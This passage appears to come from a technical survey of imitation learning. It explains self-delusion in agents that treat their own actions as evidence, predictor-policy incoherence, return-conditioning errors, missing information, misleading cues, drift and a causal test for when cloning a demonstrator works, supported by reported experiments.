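Ortega and Braun had earlier derived the general procedure, which they call the Bayesian control rule. They assume a finite set of possible environments, each with a demonstrator designed for it, and prove that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right demonstrator under two conditions, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness requires the evidence against each wrong environment to stay within a fixed distance of its average, whichever demonstrator the agent is following. Consistency requires that if an environment looks the same as the true one to an agent following the right demonstrator, its own demonstrator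 eventually chooses the same actions as the right one. Otherwise the agent could keep switching between the two demonstrators without seeing evidence to decide between them.

Ortega and Braun also tested the Bayesian control rule on bandits with ten arms and unknown payout rates, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. The rule did better than a simpler method that usually pulls the arm with the best record and occasionally picks one at random, which levelled off at pulling the best arm about 60 per cent of the time. A method based on Gittins indices, which are scores for each arm that take hours to compute in advance, earned more than the rule in the early rounds, but the rule eventually matched it. Vuorio and colleagues also caution that the interventional policy is not guaranteed to discover θ as fast as possible, because it does not choose actions for the information they would bring.

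### When the error is large and when it is negligible

The conditional policy combines sound evidence from results with spurious evidence from the agent's own actions, and the size of its error depends on which kind has more influence. Vuorio and colleagues expect large errors when the demonstrator is predictable and the environment is random, and small errors in the opposite case. They tested this in the five-armed bandit by varying how random each was. The interventional policy performed about as well as the demonstrator throughout, but the conditional policy did so only when the demonstrator's choices were more random than the payouts.

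If the best arm paid out with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, a failed pull would divide the odds that the pulled arm is best by nine, which outweighs the factor of six from the agent's own choice. The conditional agent's belief that the arm is best would then fall from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. The correct figure would be 3 per cent, so the agent would learn in the right direction but too slowly. A better demonstrator makes the problem worse. If the demonstrator always pulled the best arm, the conditional agent would become certain that whichever arm it pulled first was best, and would stay certain however often that arm failed.

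The error can also be large when θ always affects the demonstrator's behaviour but only sometimes affects the results. A driver who has heard a forecast of ice may drive slowly all night, even if only a few bridges freeze. A car that imitates this driver gets evidence about ice from the road only on those bridges, but it wrongly treats its own speed as evidence about ice at every moment.

The error is negligible if observations reveal θ almost completely, and it disappears if the recorded agent did not know θ either, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) builds this condition into its theory by assuming that its policy's actions do not change the posterior over the latent variable. Under that assumption, a model can forecast several observations ahead by multiplying its one-step predictions, with the planned actions as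 fixed inputs.

### Why recordings alone do not supply the correction

An agent that has the formula can easily drop one factor from it, but a network trained on records has only learned to predict the next entry and contains no separate factor for an engineer to remove. Engineers can instead train the network to follow the interventional policy from the start. Ortega and colleagues show how to do this when the demonstrator is present during training and can say which action it would have taken in each situation the agent reaches.

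Training from recordings alone fails as soon as the agent's action differs from the recorded one. Suppose the demonstrator pulled arm 2 and the agent pulls arm 3. The rest of the record shows only what followed arm 2. Switching to a record that begins with arm 3 doesn't solve the problem, because the demonstrator in that record may have known that arm 3 was best. Arm 3 is best in 60 per cent of the records that begin with it, but in only 20 per cent of the cases in which an uninformed agent pulls it. Switching records would therefore teach the agent to treat its own choice of arm 3 as evidence that the arm is best. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the data contained every possible sequence, and in 2021 they described training from recordings alone as an open problem.

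A small example shows why the interventional policy is not identifiable from the records. Suppose a demonstrator takes two actions, each 0 or 1. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 82 per cent of the time. The demonstrator may have a habit of repeating itself. Or it may know a hidden fact θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and match each action to it with probability 0.9. The two actions then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If habit explains the match, the interventional policy repeats the agent's own first action with probability 0.82. If hidden knowledge explains it, the agent's first action provides no information about θ, so the policy repeats that action with probability 0.5.

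Longer records alone do not resolve the ambiguity, because a demonstrator with no hidden information could produce the same records if both it and its environment responded directly to everything that had happened so far. Ruling out this explanation requires assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues prove that the interventional policy can be identified from infinitely long records under three conditions: the hidden fact never changes, the demonstrator and environment respond only to that fact and the current situation, and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring.

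### How self-delusion relates to confounded records

Researchers disagree about whether self-delusion is the same problem as confounding in observational data. Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that the two are "unrelated", but Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues say in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that Zhang and colleagues had already described "the same problem" in their work on causal imitation learning. Kaddour and colleagues attribute the delusion to a hidden common cause of the agent's action and its outcome, and Vuorio and colleagues also attribute it to latent confounding.

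Confounding and self-delusion both arise because the demonstrator knew something that the records omit. Confounding limits what anyone can compute from the records. Self-delusion is an error in how an agent uses a model while it acts, and it can occur even if the model is perfect. In the five-armed bandit, the conditional policy fails even though the agent knows every probability.

Confounding can also harm imitation without self-delusion. In the simplified motorway example, the imitator makes a single choice and has no past actions to misread, yet it still cannot match the driver.

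A network trained on confounded records cannot learn the interventional policy without further assumptions. Including θ in the records removes both this problem and the agent's misreading of its own actions, provided the agent can also see θ when it acts.

The footnote may conflict less with the other papers than it appears to. Two of the three works it cites concern models that learn to rely on accidental features of their training data, such as the background of a picture. That is indeed a different problem from self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues themselves call θ a confounder, and say its presence in the records makes them difficult to train from.

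A hidden cause does not create this problem if it affects only the demonstrator's actions and not the results. Suppose some drivers always pass obstacles on the left and others on the right, purely out of preference. A conditional agent that passes the first obstacle on the left will infer that it is a left-passing driver and keep passing on the left. Its journeys will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. An interventional agent would not treat its first choice as evidence of which driver it was imitating, so it might change sides at each obstacle. Treating its own action as evidence misleads an agent about ice, because its choice cannot affect the ice, but helps it keep a consistent driving style.

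### Conditioning on success

An agent's records often come from many demonstrators of different ability, and may not identify who was acting. To get good behaviour from such data, engineers can label each record with its outcome and have the model predict what a successful demonstrator would do. Douglas and colleagues show that this introduces a second error, in which the hidden fact is who will make the later decisions.

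A three-round game illustrates the problem. In each round, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who starts with a diamond but later plays a heart always loses. A player who starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever the later cards are.

Suppose the records come from players who choose every card at random. Those who start with a diamond win only 1/4 of the time, because they usually play a heart later. Those who start with a heart win 1/2 of the time. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

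P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

An agent that imitates the winners will start with a diamond in only a third of its games. When it does, it will always win, because it will play two more diamonds, as every winner who started that way did. It usually avoids the best opening because random players who started with a diamond tended not to play two more. As a result, it wins only 2/3 of its games.

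Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) explain in the follow-up paper, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, that the agent finds the action that would lead to success if the recorded players made the later choices, when it should find the one that would lead to success if it made those choices itself. Better prediction does not help, because the agent already predicts the recorded players perfectly.

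### Retraining on the agent's own successes

The agent can correct this error by playing the game itself and training on the games it won. Its own diamond openings always win and its heart openings win half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Its win rate rises from 2/3 to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10.

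Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges to an optimal policy. Their theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, a known starting point, and a reward that the agent either receives or doesn't receive at the end. The agent must see everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, and its initial policy must give every action some probability in every situation. The theorem treats each round of retraining as exact, as if the agent had unlimited games to learn from.

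The proof works backwards from the last step. If only one decision remains, k rounds of retraining give action a a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × P(success | a)^k

where π₀ is the initial policy. As k grows, any action with less than the highest chance of success becomes negligible compared with the best ones. Once the later decisions have settled, the same argument applies to the decision before them. If several actions are equally good, the agent keeps choosing among them in the proportions of the initial policy.

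The initial policy must include every action. A player who never starts with a diamond will have no diamond openings among its successes, so retraining will never introduce one. Such a player could be perfectly coherent, meaning that its choices fit its own future behaviour, and still win only half its games. Karwowski and Douglas refine the definition of incoherence to separate coherence from optimality. They also prove that a round of retraining never lowers the expected return, which is the total reward an agent can expect.

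Karwowski and Douglas show that when actions have fully predictable effects on the next situation, k rounds of retraining have the same result as raising the chance of success to the power k. In the card game, an agent retrained once behaves like random players whose cards would have won twice in a row. This equivalence fails if the effects of actions are partly random, and they say their understanding of random environments is limited to negative results.

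They also tested their measure of incoherence in 140 small, randomly chosen environments. They retrained an agent four times in each environment, starting from random behaviour, and found that its return rose as incoherence fell. The two changes had an average correlation of 0.978. Incoherence was also greater where the best response to random later play differed more often from optimal play, though that correlation was only 0.395.

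### The padlock and tic-tac-toe experiments

Douglas and colleagues ran one experiment on each error. For self-delusion, they used a game in which a padlock with 15 switches opens when the switches match a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the other five changed at random from game to game. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learned to predict their moves without seeing the code.

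In the records, the lock always opens once a demonstrator has set all the switches. The trained model therefore predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last few switches itself, as if it had known the code. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. The divergence was 1.386, the same value as for a forecast of certain success when the true chance is one in four.

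The researchers then trained the model further on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures. This removes the delusion because the model's moves in these attempts do not depend on the changing part of the code, so they no longer carry information about it. The method requires a real padlock, with a fresh code each time, on which the model can try its moves, but nobody has to reveal the code to the model.

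The distance fell to 0.177, but the model's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 per cent to 17.1 per cent. An agent that flips each of the five uncertain switches once passes through six of their 32 possible settings, or 19 per cent, so the retrained model did no better than that. The demonstrations were still valuable, since a model trained from scratch on random moves succeeded only 0.05 per cent of the time.

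To test for incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then asked it to play like a winner against an opponent who moved at random. They retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games, always with the model moving first, and repeated the experiment four times. They did the same with a model that predicted moves without being asked to win. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

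| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to win, moving first | 0.713 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Asked to win, moving second | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.683 |
| Not asked to win, moving first | 0.573 | 0.725 | 0.768 |
| Not asked to win, moving second | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.318 |

The model that was asked to win improved in both positions, mostly in the first round of retraining. The other model improved when it moved first but became slightly worse when it moved second, a position its retraining games never included.

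Incoherence fell and then rose. For the model that was asked to win, the measured distance between its moves and those of the unconditioned model went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then to 4.63 when it moved first, and from 6.06 to 5.20 and then to 5.68 when it moved second. Douglas and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit of many rounds, so these figures do not contradict it. However, the experiment confirms the predicted improvement only in play, not in coherence.

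Both experiments used small models and simple games. Douglas and colleagues say the next step is to study full-scale language models, which may build on their own false statements in a similar way. They also suggest that designers might sometimes deliberately leave these errors in place to prevent a powerful model from carrying out dangerous plans that require many good decisions in a row.

### Mistaking luck for skill

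A successful record may also reflect good luck that no demonstrator could have known about, which matters for methods that condition on the return. The best-known is the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return that eventually followed. An engineer sets a high target return, and the model outputs the actions that usually went with it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small network without the transformer does about as well on most standard simulated movement tasks, which suggests that conditioning on the return accounts for most of the performance.

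Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how imitating records that have a desired return fails when results are partly random. In their example, a safe action always earns 1. A gamble earns 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that its average return is −2.5. A third action, also a gamble, never earns exactly 1. The recorded agent chose each action equally often. Among the records with a return of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain the first gamble. An agent that imitates these records will gamble a third of the time and earn 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data would not help, because the agent would still leave out the failed gambles, whose return is not 1.

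Ortega and colleagues regard this as another form of delusion. The agent selects its goal, but the model treats the goal as something it has observed and infers that the hidden circumstances are favourable. Paster and colleagues state that, with unlimited data, an agent can reliably achieve a goal that occurs in the records by conditioning on it if and only if knowing that the goal was reached would not change the predictions of what follows each action. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling example, because knowing the return reveals that the gamble paid off.

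Their remedy, called ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that a record's group gives no information about the random events in it. The agent then conditions on a group's average return. In the gambling example, all records of the same gamble could form one group, with an average of −2.5, so asking for a high return would no longer select it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.00 in the gambling task and a Decision Transformer scored −0.02. ESPER also scored higher in the board game Connect Four against an opponent who played partly at random (0.99 versus 0.80) and in the number puzzle 2048 (0.81 versus 0.57).

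Retraining on the agent's own successes would also solve the gambling example if success means a return of 1. The probability of gambling would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9. But retraining would not help if the agent could reach its target only by gambling. If a gamble paid 5 in one case out of ten and lost heavily in the others, every record with a return of 5 would contain that gamble, and an agent targeting that return would choose it every time, before and after retraining. According to the economics survey, conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail of possible returns rather than a high average.

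## What imitators did in experiments when the demonstrator saw more

An imitator that fails in an experiment may have lacked information that the demonstrator had, but other faults produce similar failures. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings of human drivers and then crashes. The cause may be missing information, if the drivers slowed down because of a weather forecast that the car never received. It may be a misleading cue, if the recordings included the dashboard and the car learned to brake when the brake light came on. The light is an effect of braking, and the pedestrian who made the driver brake was in full view. Or the cause may be drift, if a small steering error took the car onto the verge, where no recorded driver had ever been.

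Engineers can get some idea of which fault an imitator has by testing it on records held out from training. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) point out in *RAIL* that if two situations look the same to the imitator but the demonstrator acts differently in them, the imitator's prediction error can never fall to zero. An imitator that relies on a misleading cue may predict held-out actions almost perfectly and fail only when it acts for itself. One that drifts may also predict well, but it tends to start correctly and fail later, especially in long tasks.

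### Missing information

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the demonstrator's policy and the policy that an imitator with less information learns from it. In one example, a game has four doors. The first opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change from game to game. The demonstrator knows the positions and always opens the door that gives 2. A perfect clone that doesn't know the positions opens one of the three at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. The clone would do better to learn the code and open the first door, but the demonstrator never uses that door.

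The positions are a hidden confounder in the strict sense, because they determine both the demonstrator's choice and the reward. Weihs and colleagues prove that perfect imitation always produces an average of this kind. If S is the full situation and f(S) is the part that the imitator sees, then

π_imitator(o) = E[π_demonstrator(S) | f(S) = o]

More data of the same kind and larger networks only bring the imitator closer to this average.

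The average can be much worse than the best the imitator could do with the information it has. Suppose a corridor has ten squares on either side of the starting point and a goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end, but the imitator sees only one square in each direction. The imitator's best plan is to walk towards one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A clone moves left or right at random until it can see an end, and takes about 91 steps on average. These figures assume that the training situations came from random exploration. If they came from the demonstrator's own journeys, the clone could also treat its own first step as evidence of where the goal is, which is the self-delusion described earlier.

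Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the demonstrator and the imitator could see. They trained 25 imitators for each combination and ran each one 200 times. Imitators performed almost as well as possible when the demonstrator saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the demonstrator saw even slightly further. The largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst results, which the researchers attribute to changes in the training situations as the imitator learned.

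Their own method, ADVISOR, combines imitation with learning from rewards. It trains a second policy only to imitate. Where that policy can reproduce the demonstrator's action, the main policy learns mainly by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mainly from rewards. In the door game, pure imitation scored −0.59, learning from rewards alone scored 0, and ADVISOR scored 1, the best average possible without knowing the positions. In a simulated home where the agent had to find a type of object, imitation alone succeeded in 13.6 per cent of attempts, rewards alone in 31.6 per cent and ADVISOR in 29.9 per cent. When the agent received the coordinates of its destination, imitation alone succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts and rewards alone in 79.0 per cent. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but one would expect these results if imitation did badly in the first task mostly because the demonstrator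 knew the destination and the agent did not.

Mammadov and colleagues tested this more directly by training imitators on four tasks in which the demonstrator saw more than the imitator, then repeating the training with both given the same information. In Corners, the agent must reach one corner of a grid, and only the demonstrator knows which. In TunnelVision, it must cross a grid of obstacles, and the demonstrator sees all the neighbouring squares while the imitator sees only the three in front. In CollectHealth, it gathers boxes in a room, and the demonstrator knows where they are while the imitator has camera images. In QuarterCheetah, it controls a running robot, and the demonstrator knows the position and speed of every joint while the imitator sees only the right half of each image.

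The table shows the imitators' success rates, except in the last column, which shows total reward. The demonstrators that the clones copied scored 1.00 in the first three tasks and 2,187 in the last.

| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, imitator sees less | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| Cloning, matched information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,113 |
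| DAgger, imitator sees less | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| DAgger, matched information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,100 |
| Rewards only, imitator sees less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |
| RAIL, imitator sees less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |

In DAgger, the demonstrator labels the situations the imitator reaches, which counters drift. DAgger helped a great deal in CollectHealth, so drift contributed to the clone's failure there. But when the clone and the demonstrator saw the same information, the clone succeeded without DAgger, which suggests that the missing information had caused the drift.

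Both conditions used the same training procedure, so too little data cannot explain the original failures. The comparison is less clean in CollectHealth because the matched imitator received a short list of positions instead of images, which also made its task easier in other ways. In QuarterCheetah, the imitator still received images, but without the mask, and its reward rose from −268 to 2,113.

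The imitators in Corners could have succeeded without knowing the target, since an agent that learned from rewards could search the corners and always reached the right one in time. But a demonstrator that goes straight to the target gives imitators no examples of searching.

RAIL therefore trains the demonstrator to act on a shared code that keeps only what both agents' observations have in common. The reward cannot alter the code, because private information would otherwise leak in. When the researchers removed this restriction, the imitator's success in Corners fell from 1.00 to 0.28. With the restriction, a separate network correctly identified the target corner from the demonstrator's code 25.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The method requires paired observations from the same moments and a demonstrator that engineers can retrain, so it cannot work with a fixed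 set of recordings of human drivers. *Racing the Clock* (2026) also varies what the demonstrator knows, comparing a planner that has full information about where objects are with one that searches room by room under uncertainty.

### A misleading cue

The brake light is an illustration from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In the paper's experiments, the misleading cue was the demonstrator's previous action. The five tasks were rocking a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, one imitator saw the ordinary screen and another saw the same screen with the previous action printed on it as a number. In the other two tasks, one imitator saw the previous action and another saw random noise in its place.

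Imitators without the cue approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the cue predicted held-out actions better but scored lower when it played. Imitators with the cue had all the information the others had, so missing information cannot explain why they performed worse.

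The cue, the previous action, is hard to tell from the true causes in the records. An appendix to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports that in the hill task, the two true causes of the demonstrator's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the previous action shared 0.65 bits. Once the researchers accounted for the preceding situation and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits. By a standard test, none of the three would count as a cause. The test fails because the preceding situation and action almost completely determine the next situation, so the true causes add almost no information about the demonstrator's action.

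De Haan and colleagues solved the problem by training one network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs. They tested different choices of inputs to ignore in the task itself and favoured those that earned high rewards. In the hill and hopping tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts.

In a study by Wang and colleagues, imitators learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Imitators that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than those that did not. But when they drove, they went little more than half as far, needed 2.94 interventions on average instead of 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38.

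In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied imitators that could work out the previous action from recent observations. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, a rule that repeats the last action is right except when the light turns green, but a car that follows this rule never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

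They tested it on six simulated robots. The demonstrators saw the full state, but the imitators saw only joint positions, without velocities or external forces. Two consecutive observations reveal roughly how fast the joints are moving, but they also help to reveal the previous action. The clones' actions were much easier to predict from their own earlier actions than the demonstrators' were, with an average squared error about 3 times lower for one robot and 38 times lower for another. The researchers then trained imitators to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped to predict the next one. The total rewards for four of the robots were as follows:

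| | One observation | Two observations | Two, with copying suppressed | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

Two faults contributed to these results. Adding the second observation helped five of the six robots, so the imitators had been missing useful information. Suppressing the copying helped further without adding any information, so they had also been relying on a misleading cue. For Hopper, one version of the method predicted the demonstrator's next action with about ten times the error of the ordinary clone, yet earned more than twice the reward. Humanoid remained far behind its demonstrator, and the experiment does not establish why.

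More demonstrations help with this fault only if they include enough cases in which the cue and the true cause disagree. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms on a continuous stream of new demonstrations. Imitators that also saw the preceding 24 observations predicted the demonstrator's actions better than those that saw only the current one, but could perform the task worse. Park and Levine leave open whether these imitators copied the previous action or met unfamiliar histories more often.

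### Robot models and the word "confounding"

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They usually build on networks already trained on images and text, and learn from large collections of robot demonstrations. Much of the recent evidence on misleading cues comes from these models.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of simulated tasks, one shown only from the left and the other only from the right. They then swapped the camera positions. The model never completed the task in its instructions. It often carried out a task from the group it had seen from that camera position, scoring 0.73 on a measure of this substitution. The model had the instruction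 throughout, so the failure came from a misleading cue rather than missing information. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would pair the same tasks with the same views.

Kim and colleagues trained the model to predict a summary of what would happen next, designed to stay the same when the viewpoint or lighting changed. This reduced the substitution score to 0.05 and raised the success rate to 0.58. In a separate test with altered camera positions, the improved model succeeded 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent for a model with the same architecture and the same artificially varied training data but no prediction step, so varied data alone was not enough. Strong performance under familiar conditions was not enough either, since a leading model called OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.3 per cent to 10.4 per cent when the camera moved.

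*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault as confounding. Its robots tend to grasp the most prominent object whatever the instruction, which the paper attributes to a "latent visual confounder" such as a familiar layout. But the robot receives both the instruction and the image, which shows the layout. The remedy compares the movement the model plans with the one it would plan if the instruction were masked, and strengthens the part that the image alone does not account for. This raised average success on a standard set of simulated tasks from 96.9 to 98.5 per cent, and success in unfamiliar real-world conditions by 52.3 percentage points. The method helps the robot make better use of information it already has. It would not help if the demonstrator knew something that neither the image nor the instruction contained.

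*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses the term more strictly and divides hidden confounders into privileged information, which the demonstrator can see, and confounders it cannot see, which act as noise that contaminates the demonstrations and creates false correlations. The layout in *CofactVLA* fits neither category because it is not hidden.

In the experiments by Tagor and colleagues, a hidden confounder created a misleading visible cue. A simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a windy maze. The demonstrator saw which way the robot was facing, while the imitator had only a compass that the wind disturbed. Ordinary imitators relied on the compass. While the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, they did about as well as imitators that ignored the compass, and sometimes better. When the pattern changed, the ordinary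 imitators never reached the goal.

In the medium-sized maze, a clone that ignored the compass succeeded in 77.9 per cent of attempts, against 87.6 per cent for the demonstrator. This clone could not see the robot's orientation either, so the missing information accounts for at most the gap of about ten points. The hidden wind is a confounder, but most of the drop in success came from using the compass, a problem that tests under the original conditions would not have revealed.

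### Drift

The clone that ignored the compass still did worse than the demonstrator in longer tasks. It achieved 88.9 per cent of the demonstrator's success rate in the medium maze, where a successful run took about 300 steps, and 71.2 per cent in a large maze, where one took about 700. In a task with a humanoid robot that took more than 1,000 steps, the figure was 30.8 per cent. In the large maze, the clone followed the demonstrator's route at first, but then it wandered into places missing from the demonstrations and could not recover.

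A small risk at each step is enough to produce such a decline. If an imitator has a one in 1,000 chance of going irretrievably wrong at each step, it has a 74 per cent chance of surviving 300 steps, 50 per cent for 700 and 37 per cent for 1,000. Mammadov and colleagues quote a general bound by Xu, Li and Yu:

V_demonstrator − V_imitator ≤ 2√2 R √ε / (1 − γ)²

V is the expected total reward, R is the largest possible size of a single reward, and ε limits the mismatch between the two policies. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.99, the total lies between −100R and 100R, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.00005.

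Since the bound shrinks with ε, anything that makes the imitator more accurate should help, including more data and a larger network. Park and Levine found that performance on simple tasks with simulated robot arms kept improving as networks grew to about half a billion parameters. More data helped less reliably. In one comparison, imitators trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than those trained on 10,000 from the same source, and making the network four times larger did not remove the difference. The researchers do not have a firm explanation.

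Training the imitator on situations it reaches itself addresses drift more directly. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) studies a robot that pushes objects aside to retrieve a target object, a task in which one different push changes everything that follows. The study gives the methods it compares the same number of labels from the demonstrator to isolate the benefit of training on the robot's own situations.

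Even with unlimited demonstrations, Park and Levine's imitators almost always failed when they chose one action at a time. They did far better when they chose 25 actions at once and carried them all out before looking again, possibly because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error. But imitators that decided at every step, using an observation up to nine steps old, also performed well, though not as well as those that chose 25 at once.

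The other likely reason is a different kind of hidden variable, the demonstrator's plan. Park and Levine's demonstrator is a program that imitates human movement by choosing a random plan, including a route, a speed and a way of gripping the object, and then following it. The current situation does not fully reveal the plan, so an imitator that makes a new decision at every step may mix several plans together. Like the habit of passing obstacles on the left, the plan is a choice rather than a fact about the world, so the imitator only needs to stick to one. When the researchers made the demonstrator draw a new plan at every step, the advantage of choosing 25 actions at once shrank but did not disappear.

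## A test for when copying still works

An imitator that sees less than its demonstrator sometimes does just as well. The missing information may affect the demonstrator's action but not the outcome, or the imitator may make up for it with something else it sees. Given a causal graph and a list of what the imitator can see, Zhang and colleagues provide a test for whether some policy is certain to match the demonstrator.

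Matching here means imitability, which requires one policy π that makes P(y | do(π)) equal to P(y) in every model that fits the graph. The matched results can be bad, since an imitator that matches a careless driver crashes just as often.

In the simplified motorway example, the driver scores 1 and a perfect clone scores 0.5. A little algebra shows that every other policy also scores 0.5. Write ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, so that any value combined with itself gives 0. The tail light is L = Z ⊕ U, and the reward is

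Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L = X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ⊕ U = X ⊕ U

Like the position of the prize in the box game, U is a coin toss that only the demonstrator can see. The driver always sets X to the opposite of U, so the reward is always 1. An imitator sees only Z, which gives no information about U, so its action differs from U half the time, whatever rule it follows.

### When the imitator sees every cause of the action

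The simplest result of Zhang and colleagues justifies behavioural cloning. Suppose the imitator sees every direct cause of the demonstrator's action, and no latent variable influences both the action and anything else in the graph. Then the demonstrator's performance is imitable with the policy P(x | direct causes), which is what cloning estimates. The clone follows the same rule as the demonstrator, so everything downstream happens as before. The result holds even if the demonstrator is incompetent or rewards are unrecorded, but it assumes exact probabilities, so it does not rule out drift caused by small errors.

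Copying works when the imitator sees every direct cause of the expert's actions, but it can also work when some are hidden. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone. Let three variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side. The horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1, and the right action is to respond exactly when it sounds. A car with cameras on all sides can work out from the traffic whether the horn is sounding and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, every policy succeeds half the time.

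### Applying the test by hand

The general test is the π-backdoor criterion. A set of inputs that the imitator can see before acting satisfies it if the set blocks every path between the action and the outcome that remains after deleting the arrows leaving the action. The demonstrator's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The imitator then clones P(x | z), where z stands for the values of those inputs.

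A path may follow arrows in either direction. A variable is a collider on a path if the arrows on both sides point into it. A collider blocks the path unless the inputs include it or one of its effects. Any other variable between the path's ends blocks the path if it is among the inputs. One block is enough to close the path.

Trying every possible set of inputs would take a long time, but Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, prove that checking a single set is enough. The procedure is then short:

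1. Draw the graph, including latent common causes.
2. List the variables that the imitator sees before acting and that are direct or indirect causes of the action or the outcome.
3. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
4. Check each remaining path between the action and the outcome. If the list blocks them all, clone the demonstrator's choices given the list. If one stays open, no other choice of inputs will work.

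Here is the procedure applied to three versions of the motorway example. In each, the footage shows the speeds and positions Z but not the tail light L.

| Version | List | Path that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L affects the driver and the reward | Z | X ← L → Y, open | Not imitable |
| L affects only the driver | Z | X ← L ← Z → Y, blocked by Z | Imitable by cloning P(x given z) |
| As above, but the footage also shows a neighbouring car braking (W), which depends on L and on the weather, and the weather affects the reward | Z | X ← L → W ← weather → Y, blocked at the collider W | Imitable from Z, but not from Z and W together |

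In the third version, the imitator does worse when it uses more information. Zhang and colleagues tested this using recordings of real motorway traffic, altered to fit the graph. They measured the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the imitator's and the driver's reward distributions. The distance was 0.0018 for an imitator that used only Z and 0.2937 for one that also used W.

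Suppose fair coins set the tail light and the weather to 0 or 1, the neighbouring car brakes if either is 1, and the driver's action copies the tail light. The reward is 1 when the action and the weather differ, and 0 otherwise, so the driver earns 1/2 on average. An imitator that ignores the neighbour and acts at random with the driver's frequencies also earns 1/2. An imitator that clones the driver's choices given the neighbour's braking earns only 1/3, because the braking depends partly on the weather and so makes the clone's action correlate with the weather, while the driver's action was independent of it.

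### Why a pass guarantees a match and a failure rules one out

Deleting the arrows that leave the action removes the routes by which it affects the outcome. If the chosen inputs block all the other routes, observing the action and setting it give the same prediction once the inputs are known. The demonstrator's results and the imitator's are then

P(y) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

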